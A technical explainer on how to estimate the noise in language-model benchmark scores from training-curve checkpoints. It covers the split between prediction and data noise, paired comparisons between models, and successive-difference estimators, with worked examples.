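# Estimating Evaluation Noise from Training Curves

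## Scores, checkpoints and three kinds of noise

Evaluation noise is the part of a language model's test score that comes from chance rather than from the model's ability. Developers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. During training, they save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at regular intervals and test these copies, called checkpoints. A run's training curve plots evaluation score against training step. The curve usually climbs, with small ups and downs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the final 30 checkpoints.

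These ups and downs take little extra work to collect, since developers often evaluate the checkpoints anyway, and they look like a convenient measure of how far to trust a score. Their size, called the curve noise, is the standard deviation of scores across nearby checkpoints of one run after removing the trend.

Take two variants of one model, A and B, which come from slightly different training recipes. On the same 100 true-or-false questions A scores 50% and B scores 52%. The training curve of each moves by about a point between checkpoints, which on this test means a single answer. Is the gap real? Two points look like a fair amount against a wobble of one, and they would look firmer still if B stayed ahead for ten checkpoints in a row. (Guessing would also give 50% on such a test, but the arithmetic below is the same for harder kinds of question.)

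### The error bar on a score

The usual yardstick is the standard error, the standard deviation of an estimated average or difference. For a score that averages N right-or-wrong answers, with p the share right, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

With p = 0.5 and N = 100, the standard error is 5 points, and it is larger for smaller tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models by reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recalls a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed after it was expanded to 500 questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 points for 36 questions and 2.2 points for 500.

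To judge a gap, researchers use its z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond ±1.96 about one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call a gap significant from that point. If the scores of A and B were independent, their variances would add, so the standard error of the gap would be √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. The 2-point gap would then have a z-score of 2/7.1, or 0.28, which is very weak evidence of a real difference.

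Using the curve noise of one point instead of the 5 lowers the standard error of the gap to 1.4 points and raises the z-score to 1.4. A gap of three points would then count as significant, whereas the formula would give it a z-score of about 0.4. The two methods' noise estimates differ by a factor of five because they measure different things.

### Where the other points come from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same 50 and 52 correct answers to separate them. Suppose both models are deterministic, so each always gives the same answer to the same question. Repeating the test would then give exactly 50 and 52 every time. The gap is still unreliable, because the 100 questions are only some of those the test's makers could have written. If A can answer half of all such questions, the number it gets right in a random draw of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100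 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Another draw might easily have given A 53 and B 49. Two models of equal ability, each right on its own random half of the questions, would finish at least two points apart in about 83% of draws.

This argument needs a population of questions to draw from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit and treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a large, unseen "super-population". Nobody can inspect that population, but the assumption turns the score into an estimate of a skill, which is what most people want from a benchmark. With it in place, three terms follow:

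- **Prediction noise** is variation in a score on fixed questions because the answers could have come out differently. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.
- **Data noise** is variation in a score because the testers could have drawn a different, equally good set of questions.
- **Total noise** is prediction noise and data noise together.

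Prediction noise is easy to measure and easy to mistake for the total noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times with different random seeds. The scores had a standard deviation below half a point on each of the five tasks measured. The paper expected little variation because the model was set to pick its most likely next word every time. It also warns against using the figure to judge whether two models differ, since every run used the same questions.

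Data noise does not always matter. Wang's example is a driving-theory test with a published list of questions, where a candidate only needs to pass that list. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions on the test, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. In its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, generalized accuracy has wider error bars, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. We can therefore know that model B is better than model A on these 100 questions without knowing whether it is better on similar ones.

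### The law of total variance

The two noises combine by a standard result of probability theory. Write A for the score on one question, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then

Var[A] = Var_x[E[A]] + E_x[Var[A]].

The subscript x means "across questions", while E and Var inside the brackets refer to repeated answers to a single question. The left-hand term of the sum is the data variance, which is the variance of the model's expected score across questions. The right-hand term is the prediction variance, which is the variance of the model's answers to a single question, averaged over all questions. Dividing each variance by N and taking the square root gives the matching standard error, but the two standard errors don't add up to the total standard error.

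A few lines of algebra confirm this for right-or-wrong questions. Let u be the chance that the model answers a given question correctly, and p the average of u over all questions. Answers to that question have variance u(1 − u), which averages to p − E[u²] over all questions. The variance of u across questions is E[u²] − p². The two add up to p − p², or p(1 − p), the quantity in the formula for the standard error. Total noise for a single answer per question therefore depends only on the average score, but the split between its two parts depends on how u varies across questions. Three imaginary models illustrate this, each scoring 50% on average and answering 100 questions once.

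| How the model answers | Data noise | Prediction noise | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
| Chance of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 50% chance on every question | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The middle row is a worked example of Miller's, with a data variance of 1/12 and a prediction variance of 1/6. Miller uses it to warn against lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a true-or-false model always gives its likelier answer, and the variances become those in the top row. Repeated tests then agree perfectly, but the total noise is still 5 points. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the total noise because it divides the prediction variance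 by the number of answers. It doesn't change the data variance, and only more questions will reduce the noise from that.

Real benchmarks also differ in the split. NIST compared word problems about small tables of data with exercises in judging whether a logical argument is valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models were more consistent on any single table problem than on any single logic exercise, but their results varied more between table problems than between logic exercises. The average score alone doesn't show this difference.

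### Two models on the same questions

The figure of 7.1 points for the gap between A and B rested on independence, as if each model had sat its own exam. They sat the same one. If the draw happened to contain easy questions, both scores rose together and the gap hardly moved. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the two models question by question:

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A, B].

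The covariance, Cov, is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and a larger covariance makes the variance of the difference smaller. The calculation requires only a table of right and wrong answers, such as this one, which is consistent with scores of 50 and 52.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 45 | 5 |
| **A wrong** | 7 | 43 |

The models share 45 successes, far more than the 26 expected if their successes were independent (0.50 × 0.52 × 100). The covariance is 0.45 − 0.26 = 0.19, and the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.38 = 0.12. That variance nearly equals the share of questions on which the models disagree, 12 out of 100. The standard error of the gap drops from 7.1 points to √(0.12/100), or 3.5 points, and the z-score doubles to 0.58.

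The gain can be larger when the models are more similar. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment. They calculate that for a typical model and its compressed copy, which have accuracy near 50% and disagree on about a tenth of the questions, treating the scores as independent makes the error look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

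Even a paired comparison cannot show that B is better than A when A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 52. In the most favourable case, B correctly answers every question that A does, plus two more. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points and the z-score is 1.4. Even this z-score overstates the evidence, because the models differ on only two questions, and if a fair coin decided which model got each one right, the same model would get both half the time.

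The law of total variance also applies to the difference A − B, and it shows that pairing can remove only data noise. The luck in A's answer to a question is independent of the luck in B's, so the two models' prediction variances add, and the covariance affects only the data variance. Suppose A and B both resemble the middle model of the earlier table and each answers 100 questions once. The prediction noise in their difference is 5.8 points, regardless of how correlated their chances of success are. The data noise is 4.1 points if those chances are uncorrelated, 2.9 points if their correlation is 0.5, and zero if they are the same on every question.

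This is why the training curve can be useful. Prediction noise is nearly all of the noise between two models that find the same questions hard, and Wang finds that it is usually the larger part for pairs of current models. In the deterministic example there was no prediction noise, and a one-point wobble was of little use.

### Which pairs of models?

How much two models have in common depends on how they are related, and people use curve noise to judge score gaps between models related in different ways.

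Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are the most closely related, because only a short stretch of training separates them. Curve noise is estimated from these pairs, so applying it to any less closely related pair is an extrapolation.

Two variants of one model share most of their history. One may be a copy of the other, quantised to store its numbers with fewer bits and save money, or both may come from applying different recipes to the same starting checkpoint, as A and B do. Score gaps between variants are often small but still matter. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the working memory and computation of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and measured a loss of 0.79 points over several datasets. Their paired test could distinguish this loss from chance, but a calculation that treated the scores as independent could not.

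Seed noise is the scatter in scores between training runs that share their data and settings but no weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. Seed noise, like the noise in a training curve, is measured on one fixed set of questions. On COPA, a benchmark of 100 two-choice questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.2 points, while the 95% confidence interval around a single model's score extended about 8.3 points to either side.

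Scores should be least correlated between unrelated models, which come from different developers and are trained on different data. Miller still expects the correlation across questions to be positive, because some questions are harder for nearly every model, and recommends pairing for these models too. The amount of data noise that remains after pairing has to be measured.

A developer who has one training curve and wants to explain a small gap in scores may be comparing any of these pairs. For which pairs does curve noise give the right error bar?

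## What makes a score move from one checkpoint to the next

Curve noise is the right error bar for comparing two other models only if their scores differ for the same reasons that neighbouring checkpoints' scores do. Suppose two neighbouring checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions, and the later one corrects 60 of the earlier one's wrong answers but misses 50 questions the earlier one got right. The score rises by only one percentage point, although 110 answers have switched between right and wrong. These switches have four possible causes.

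A score may rise because the model has improved, but training usually adds very little between two neighbouring checkpoints. A run that climbs 50 points over 500 checkpoints gains a tenth of a point per checkpoint on average, and usually less near the end.

The score may also have moved because the model sampled different words. On a question that it solves 70% of the time, two attempts will have different results 42% of the time, even if training changed nothing in between.

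Small changes in the weights can flip a model's answers to borderline questions. Suppose a checkpoint gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 50.4% and always chooses the likelier answer. If a little more training lowers that probability to 49.8%, the answer becomes "no" and the score on that question drops from 1 to 0. Setting the temperature to zero makes this problem worse, because if the model sampled its answer, its chance of being correct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

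The last cause is a shared shift, which moves the chance of success on many questions in the same direction. For example, a model may start to cut its reasoning short, or stray more often from the answer format the grading software requires. Real improvement also affects many questions together, but it lasts, whereas a shared shift may reverse at the next checkpoint. Scores from only two checkpoints aren't enough to distinguish them.

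A model's general tendencies fluctuate during training. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that learn by filling in missing words. It found that their gender biases about every profession tested kept fluctuating considerably after the training loss, the error that training reduces, had levelled off. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checkers, found that training changed the models' reactions even to meaningless details about a speaker. The effect of a favourite-colour emoji moved by up to 2.9 points, as much as the effect of the speaker's job. Neither study measured benchmark scores, but such a tendency could affect many benchmark answers at once.

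### Adding up the questions

Write dᵢ for the change on question i: 1 if the answer went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. The change in the score, D, is the average of dᵢ over all N questions. The questions stay fixed. What could have turned out differently is the model's choice of words and the training examples it happened to see between the two checkpoints. The variance of D is then

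Var[D] = (1/N²) × ( Σ Var[dᵢ] + Σ Cov[dᵢ, dⱼ] ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different questions, counted in both orders. If v is the average variance and c the average covariance, this becomes

Var[D] = v/N + (1 − 1/N) × c.

The term v/N shrinks as the test grows. The other term approaches c and stays there.

For example, suppose each answer has a 10% chance of flipping, with both directions equally likely, so v is 0.10. Suppose also that training between the checkpoints either raises the chance of success on every question by one percentage point or lowers it on every question by the same amount, with equal probability, so c is 0.01², or 0.0001. The table gives the standard deviation of the change in score.

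| Number of questions | Independent flips alone | Shared shift alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |

The correlation between any two questions in this example is 0.0001/0.10, or one in a thousand. This is too small to notice by looking at two questions, but a test of 1,000 questions has almost a million pairwise covariance terms, and together they double the variance.

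A model's drift towards answering "yes" raises its score on questions whose right answer is "yes" and lowers it on the rest. On a test with equal numbers of both, the gains and losses cancel. If 60% of the right answers are "yes", a model that becomes ten percentage points more likely to say "yes" to every question gains six points and loses four, so its score rises by two points without any gain in ability.

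The formula also separates the causes. Let mᵢ be the change in the model's chance of success on question i, and let Lᵢ be the variance from sampling, which is u(1 − u) for a chance of success u, added up over the two checkpoints. Then

Var[D] = (1/N²) × ( Σ Lᵢ + Σ Var[mᵢ] + Σ Cov[mᵢ, mⱼ] ).

Sampling contributes no covariance, because the model's answers to different questions are sampled independently. The variances of mᵢ represent weight changes that affect questions individually, and the covariances represent changes that shift scores on several questions together. Real improvement appears in the average of mᵢ and does not add to the variance. Wang counts both sampling and the effects of a few training steps as prediction noise, because training can add more noise than signal over so few steps.

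### Testing one checkpoint several times

Researchers can measure the sampling part on its own by evaluating a single checkpoint repeatedly. The weights and questions stay the same, so every mᵢ is zero and only the sampled answers differ. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 0.9 points across repeated tests and 1.5 points across nearby checkpoints. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of √(1.5² − 0.9²) = 1.2 points from weight changes. If a test instead compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, nothing is sampled, so repeated tests should give the same score and all the movement between checkpoints comes from the weights.

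This works only if the software that runs the model also stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's yes/no behaviour halved over seven weeks, although the recorded model identifier had not changed. Another component matched its earlier value to three decimals. The paper could not determine from its data which part of the serving system was responsible. Running the repeats close together in time, on one's own machines where possible, is safer.

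Two papers report repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning and tested the larger ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and the smaller ones on the AIME, a mathematics competition. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) used AMC and AIME competition problems and took 32 answers per question in every run.

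| Test | Questions | Answers per question in each run | Runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 to 1.3 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 to 5.6 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 32 | 3 | 0.7 to 1.2 points |
| AMC 2023 | 83 | 32 | 3 | 0.2 to 0.8 points |

The two sets of AIME results agree well. Averaging 32 answers should divide the sampling noise by √32, or 5.7, which would reduce a range of 3.5–5.6 points to 0.6–1.0. The problems come from different years, but both papers include versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. A four-point difference between two checkpoints on one pass through the AIME may therefore be only sampling noise.

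Lowering the temperature may not remove this noise when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two sets of supporting software. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which builds on this work, repeated runs diverge within the first few percent of their text. An early difference can change everything the agent does afterwards. The same source estimates that averaging away the noise takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

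### Two estimates of the same noise

With so few runs, it matters how one calculates the noise. Wang compares two estimators. The obvious one takes the average score of each run and calculates the variance of those averages. The other calculates the variance of the repeated answers to each question, averages these variances over the questions and divides by N. If A is the score on one question, both rest on the equation

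Var[(1/N) Σ Aᵢ] = (1/N²) Σ Var[Aᵢ],

which holds when the answers to different questions are independent.

To compare the two estimators, Wang simulates a test of 100 questions in which every answer is a fair coin flip, runs it five times, and repeats the exercise 10,000 times. The true standard error is 5 points. Both estimators give the right variance on average, but the estimates based on whole-run averages have about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimates. The whole-run estimate uses only five numbers and is typically off by about 70%, while the per-question estimate uses all 500 answers and is typically off by about 3%.

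On SWE-bench Verified, each standard deviation is calculated from eight run averages, so its uncertainty is about a quarter of its own size. Much of the range from 0.5 to 1.3 points could therefore be estimation error rather than real differences in noise between checkpoints. Anyone who has kept the individual answers can use them to get a better estimate without doing more runs.

The per-question estimate fails for training seeds because it misses the covariances between questions. When a model samples its answers, the randomness is independent across questions. But a training seed produces one set of weights, which the model uses to answer every question. If a seed happens to produce a model that says "yes" too often, many answers change together. Wang notes that the per-question estimate still measures the variance we would see if we trained a new model with a fresh seed for each question.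 The variance of the whole-run averages includes the covariances, so the two estimators no longer measure the same thing.

Checkpoints have the same problem, since each is also one set of weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, adding up the per-question variances gives a standard deviation of 1.0 point for the change in score, but the true figure is 1.4. For a training curve, we therefore need to estimate the noise from whole scores, even though that estimate is imprecise. The per-question answers are still worth keeping, because if the whole-score variance exceeds the per-question estimate by more than chance would explain, that is a sign that answers move together.

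### Flips late in training

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found that results on many questions do not settle down as training goes on. They followed seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through training on Japanese, English and computer code. Scores generally rose over the long run but fluctuated in the short run in every category of task except machine translation.

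Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, roughly a hundred of them, the overall score averaged 47.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Most single categories varied more, with standard deviations of 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions, 2.5 for entity linking (matching names in a text to the things they refer to) and 1.8 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mathematical reasoning had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Movements in different categories partly cancel, so the overall score alone makes the model look much steadier than it was in most categories.

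Nishida and colleagues also plotted the answers to ten individual questions from each of three datasets. Some answers settled, but many kept switching between right and wrong long after the early phase of training. In the three categories for which the paper compares model sizes, the average change between consecutive checkpoints was not consistently related to size.

The paper suggests that whole scores may move because these individual flips add up. In one sense this must be true, because a score is an average of individual answers. But the same number of flips can move a score a little or a lot, depending on whether they tend to go the same way at the same time, and plots of separate questions aren't enough to tell whether they do.

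### When more questions do not help

If flips were independent, a large enough test would have a smooth training curve. Heineman and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of benchmarks. Adding questions helped every benchmark at first, but some gained little beyond about 1,000. Their clearest case is AutoBencher, about 33,000 multiple-choice questions they generated with a language model. It was the largest benchmark in the comparison but had the highest checkpoint noise. Just 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of school science questions, gave a steadier score than all of AutoBencher.

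Their figures allow a rough check. On AutoBencher, their 13-billion-parameter model scored about 52%, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 points over its last 30 checkpoints. Independent flips cannot produce more noise than the ordinary standard error, which is 0.28 points here. The observed noise is more than twice as large, so many answers must have changed together. Heineman and colleagues did not remove the trend before calculating their noise, so the cause could have been either a temporary shared shift or a steady climb of about two points over those 30 checkpoints.

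Heineman and colleagues describe BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, as having low statistical variability but high checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise. Its noise relative to the average score was 2.4% for the smallest model compared, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and fell to 1.6%, 1.3% and 0.6% for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion. HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most likely continuation of a text, had noise of 0.5% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the others.

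For the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored about 84% on BoolQ, 1.3% amounts to 1.1 points. Independent flips could produce that much only on a test of about 1,100 questions or fewer, and only if the model had the same 84% chance on every question. BoolQ's public validation set is about three times that size. If the evaluation used all of it, a trend or a shared shift must also have contributed.

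One possible cause is a drift towards answering "yes" or "no". If 60% of the right answers were "yes", a swing of five or six points in how often the model says "yes" would move the score by 1.1 points. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also notes that average accuracy can hide this bias, because a model can score well overall while getting nearly all the questions of one kind right and nearly all of the other kind wrong. But these results compare finished models, so they don't show whether a single model's bias changes from one checkpoint to the next.

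On BoolQ, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models trained on different data by the checkpoint noise. For models with one billion parameters, the ratio was 1.5 when they measured accuracy and 64.8 when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. We would expect a gap like this if many questions lay close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", where a slight change in probability flips the answer. The result fits either of two explanations for those flips: they could be independent, or a small drift towards one answer could cause many of them at once.

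A shared shift is therefore a plausible cause of BoolQ's noise, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it. A simple test, still missing, would be to count the "yes" answers at each checkpoint and see whether accuracy rises on the "yes" questions when it falls on the "no" questions.

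## Computing a noise estimate from a training curve

Since many answers can change together, curve noise has to be calculated from the scatter of overall scores. Several methods exist, and they can give estimates that differ by almost half on the same curve. Here are ten invented scores, in percent, from evenly spaced checkpoints of one run.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
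|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 50.2 | 51.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

The scores fluctuate while trending upward, with the best-fitting straight line rising by about 0.2 points per checkpoint. Curve noise is the size of the fluctuations after removing this trend. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the scores, x̄ is their average, Δᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ is the change from one checkpoint to the next, and eᵢ is the distance of xᵢ from the fitted line.

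| Estimate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ) | 0.78 points |
| Relative standard deviation | the line above, divided by x̄ | 1.5% |
| Total variation minus improvement | ( Σ abs(Δᵢ) − (xₙ − x₁) ) / (n − 1) | 0.58 points |
| Mean absolute change | Σ abs(Δᵢ) / (n − 1) | 0.84 points |
| Residuals around a straight line | √( Σ eᵢ² / (n − 2) ) | 0.54 points |
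| Half the mean squared successive difference, as a square root | √( ΣΔᵢ² / (2(n − 1)) ) | 0.65 points |

### Spread around the average

The plain standard deviation treats every departure from the average as noise, including the climb. If the true score rises by b points per checkpoint and the noise has standard deviation σ, the variance of n scores comes out at about

σ² + b²(n² − 1)/12.

The factor (n² − 1)/12 is the variance of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the invented series, the climb contributes 0.35 to the total variance of 0.61, so more than half of the apparent noise comes from learning.

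The error caused by a steady climb in scores grows quickly with the number of checkpoints. Suppose scores climb by 0.1 points per checkpoint, which is hard to see by eye, and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Over 30 checkpoints, the climb adds 0.01 × 899/12, or about 0.75, to the true variance of 0.25. The estimated standard deviation is then 1.0 point, twice the true value. It would be about 0.8 with 20 checkpoints, about 0.6 with ten, and close to 0.5 with five.

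Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of the final n checkpoints' scores divided by their average. The division lets them compare measures with different units, such as accuracy and probability-based scores, but it also makes the result depend on how good the model is. One point of noise is 25% of a score of 4% but only 1.25% of a score of 80%. On Minerva MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, their relative noise was 54% for the smallest model and 9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. A higher average score would lower the relative noise even if the noise in points stayed the same. To judge a gap in points, we have to multiply the relative noise by the average score.

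Subtracting a fitted line removes a steady climb, and the divisor n − 2 accounts for estimating the line's slope and intercept from the data. If the curve is levelling off, a straight line leaves the bend in the residuals, so the noise estimate is too large. But a very flexible curve follows the noise and makes the estimate too small. A curve with ten free coefficients would pass through all ten scores and give a noise estimate of zero. Many developers smooth their curves with a moving average, which also underestimates the noise, though less severely, because each score is part of the average it is compared with. For independent noise, the residuals around a three-point moving average have a standard deviation of only 0.82σ.

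### Steps between neighbouring checkpoints

The other estimates use only the change from one checkpoint to the next. A slow climb adds little to any single change, so these estimates don't require choosing a trend line.

Heineman and colleagues' total variation adds up the sizes of all the steps and subtracts the net improvement, so upward steps cancel out and each fall counts twice. In the invented series, the falls add up to 2.6 points. Doubling that and dividing by the nine steps gives the 0.58 in the table. A score that rises alternately by 0.1 and 0.5 points never falls, so the formula gives zero even though the score wobbles around a straight line. On a flat curve with normally distributed noise, the formula gives about 1.13σ. Therefore, no single factor can convert the result into a standard deviation.

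Total variation over a whole run can still be used to rank benchmarks. Across the benchmarks in the study, which used one-billion-parameter models for this comparison, it correlated with the relative standard deviation of the last checkpoints with an R² of 0.95. The study uses the late-checkpoint measure because it requires far fewer evaluations. That measure also correlated with the noise between repeated runs, which is a separate matter. The high R² means that benchmarks with a noisy run also tend to have a noisy ending, but the two numbers are not necessarily equal, and the correlation doesn't show how many points of either are due to a trend.

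Leaving out the subtraction gives the mean absolute change. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used it in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* to choose benchmarks for LilMoo, a 0.6-billion-parameter Hindi model. They evaluated checkpoints about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) apart on ten benchmarks. The mean absolute change was below one point on most of them and noticeably higher on IITP-MR (film review classification) and Global PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

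The mean absolute change doesn't distinguish learning from noise. A score that gained exactly one point at every checkpoint would have a mean absolute change of one point and no noise. Fatimah and colleagues so also checked whether scores rose consistently with training, and on that basis they kept Global PIQA and dropped IITP-MR. Their third measure, a benchmark's average score divided by its standard deviation over training, was less helpful. If two benchmarks have the same average and the same noise, the one on which the model learns more rates worse.

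For normally distributed noise without a trend, the mean absolute change is 2σ/√π. Hoel (1946), in *The Efficiency of the Mean Moving Range*, multiplied it by √π/2, or about 0.89, to estimate σ, and showed that this estimate is nearly as precise as the one from squared changes. In the invented series, a mean absolute change of 0.84 points gives an estimated σ of 0.75 points. Nishida and colleagues use the mean absolute change without this conversion and call it "mean total variation", so it helps to check which quantity a paper reports before comparing its figures with a standard deviation.

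### Half the mean squared successive difference

Squaring the steps gives a simpler correction for noise. Each step contains the noise of two checkpoints as well as one step's worth of learning, so for independent noise its square averages 2σ² + b². Halving that gives

σ² + b²/2.

The error term does not depend on the number of checkpoints. In the example with b = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and 30 checkpoints, the climb adds 0.005 to the variance instead of 0.75, so the noise estimate is 0.505 points instead of 1.0.

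The method comes from *The mean square successive difference* (1941), by Kent, Hart, John von Neumann and colleagues. *One-dimensional Nonstationary Process Variance Function Estimation* (2016) credits that paper with using differences between successive observations to estimate the variance of independent errors, and notes that differencing cancels a gradually changing mean. With independent noise and no trend, the method needs about one and a half times as many checkpoints as the plain standard deviation to be equally precise.

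A steep climb still inflates the estimate, but repeating the calculation with scores two, three or more checkpoints apart makes it possible to correct for this. At a gap of k checkpoints, a steady climb of b per checkpoint adds k²b²/2 to the estimate. *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function* (2013) describes Tong and Wang's method, which fits a straight line to these estimates as a function of k². The height of the line at k² = 0 estimates σ² with the climb removed.

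### When neighbouring scores are correlated

All of this assumes that the noise at one checkpoint is unrelated to the noise at the next. Randomly sampled answers meet that assumption. A shared shift may not, because a model that has started to say "yes" too often may go on doing so for several checkpoints. If ρ is the correlation between the noise at neighbouring checkpoints, half the mean squared successive difference averages

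σ²(1 − ρ) + b²/2.

If the curve isn't climbing and neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is only 0.71σ. The plain standard deviation over 30 checkpoints is still about 0.97σ if the correlation halves with each further checkpoint.

Comparing checkpoints that are further apart reduces the error from correlation but increases the error from the climb. The table shows this trade-off when the true noise is 0.5 points, the correlation starts at 0.5 and halves with each further checkpoint, and the score climbs 0.1 points per checkpoint.

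| Gap between compared checkpoints | Correlation only | Climb only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 points | 0.50 points | 0.36 points |
| 2 | 0.43 points | 0.52 points | 0.46 points |
| 4 | 0.48 points | 0.57 points | 0.56 points |
| 8 | 0.50 points | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |

Correlated noise makes the estimate rise and then level off as the gap widens, whereas a steady climb in the curve makes it rise faster and faster. If both are present, no gap is guaranteed to give an accurate estimate. *ACF estimation via difference schemes for a semiparametric model with m-dependent errors* (2019) addresses this problem for errors whose correlation disappears beyond m steps, so that observations m + 1 steps apart have independent noise. We can't be sure in advance that a training run has such a cut-off.

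When a score drifts up for ten checkpoints and then down for ten, we can treat the drift as a trend and subtract it, or treat it as slow noise and keep it. No formula removes this ambiguity, and the right choice depends on the comparison. If another run could have drifted the other way at the same point in training, the error bar should include the drift.

A quick check for correlation between neighbouring scores is to divide the sum of the squared steps by the sum of the squared distances from the average, a ratio described in MathWorld's *von Neumann Ratio*. The ratio lies between 0 and 4. A value near 2 suggests little correlation, a lower value suggests positive correlation, and a higher value suggests that scores alternate.

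The invented series has a ratio of 1.4, but an upward trend lowers the ratio just as correlation does. Subtracting the fitted line raises the ratio to 3.0. The successive-difference estimate (0.65) is higher than the one from residuals (0.54) because the scores happen to alternate between higher and lower values.

Ten scores are too few to read much into this ratio. *Distribution of the Ratio of the Mean Square Successive Difference* (von Neumann, 1941) studied how much the ratio varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about 0.6 for ten independent scores and about 0.35 for 30, so even with 30 checkpoints you can reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation.

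### How many checkpoints are enough?

Heineman and colleagues use a standard result to choose n, the number of scores. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with sample standard deviation s and true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. From this they calculate that nine is the smallest n that gives s a 95% chance of lying within one σ of the true σ.

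That condition is very loose, because it accepts any estimate between zero and twice the true noise. Two checkpoints are enough to satisfy it with a probability of 95.4%. Nine are needed for the stricter condition that the estimate be within 50% of σ. So nine checkpoints are enough to tell a noise of 0.5 points from one of 1.0, but hardly from one of 0.7.

They also tested this on real scores from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints and counted how often the subset's standard deviation was within 20% of the standard deviation for all 30.

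| Benchmark | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39% | 65% | 97% |
| ARC Challenge | 44% | 70% | 98% |
| GSM8K | 49% | 77% | 99% |
| BoolQ | 16% | 45% | 88% |
| MMLU | 0% | 0% | 54% |

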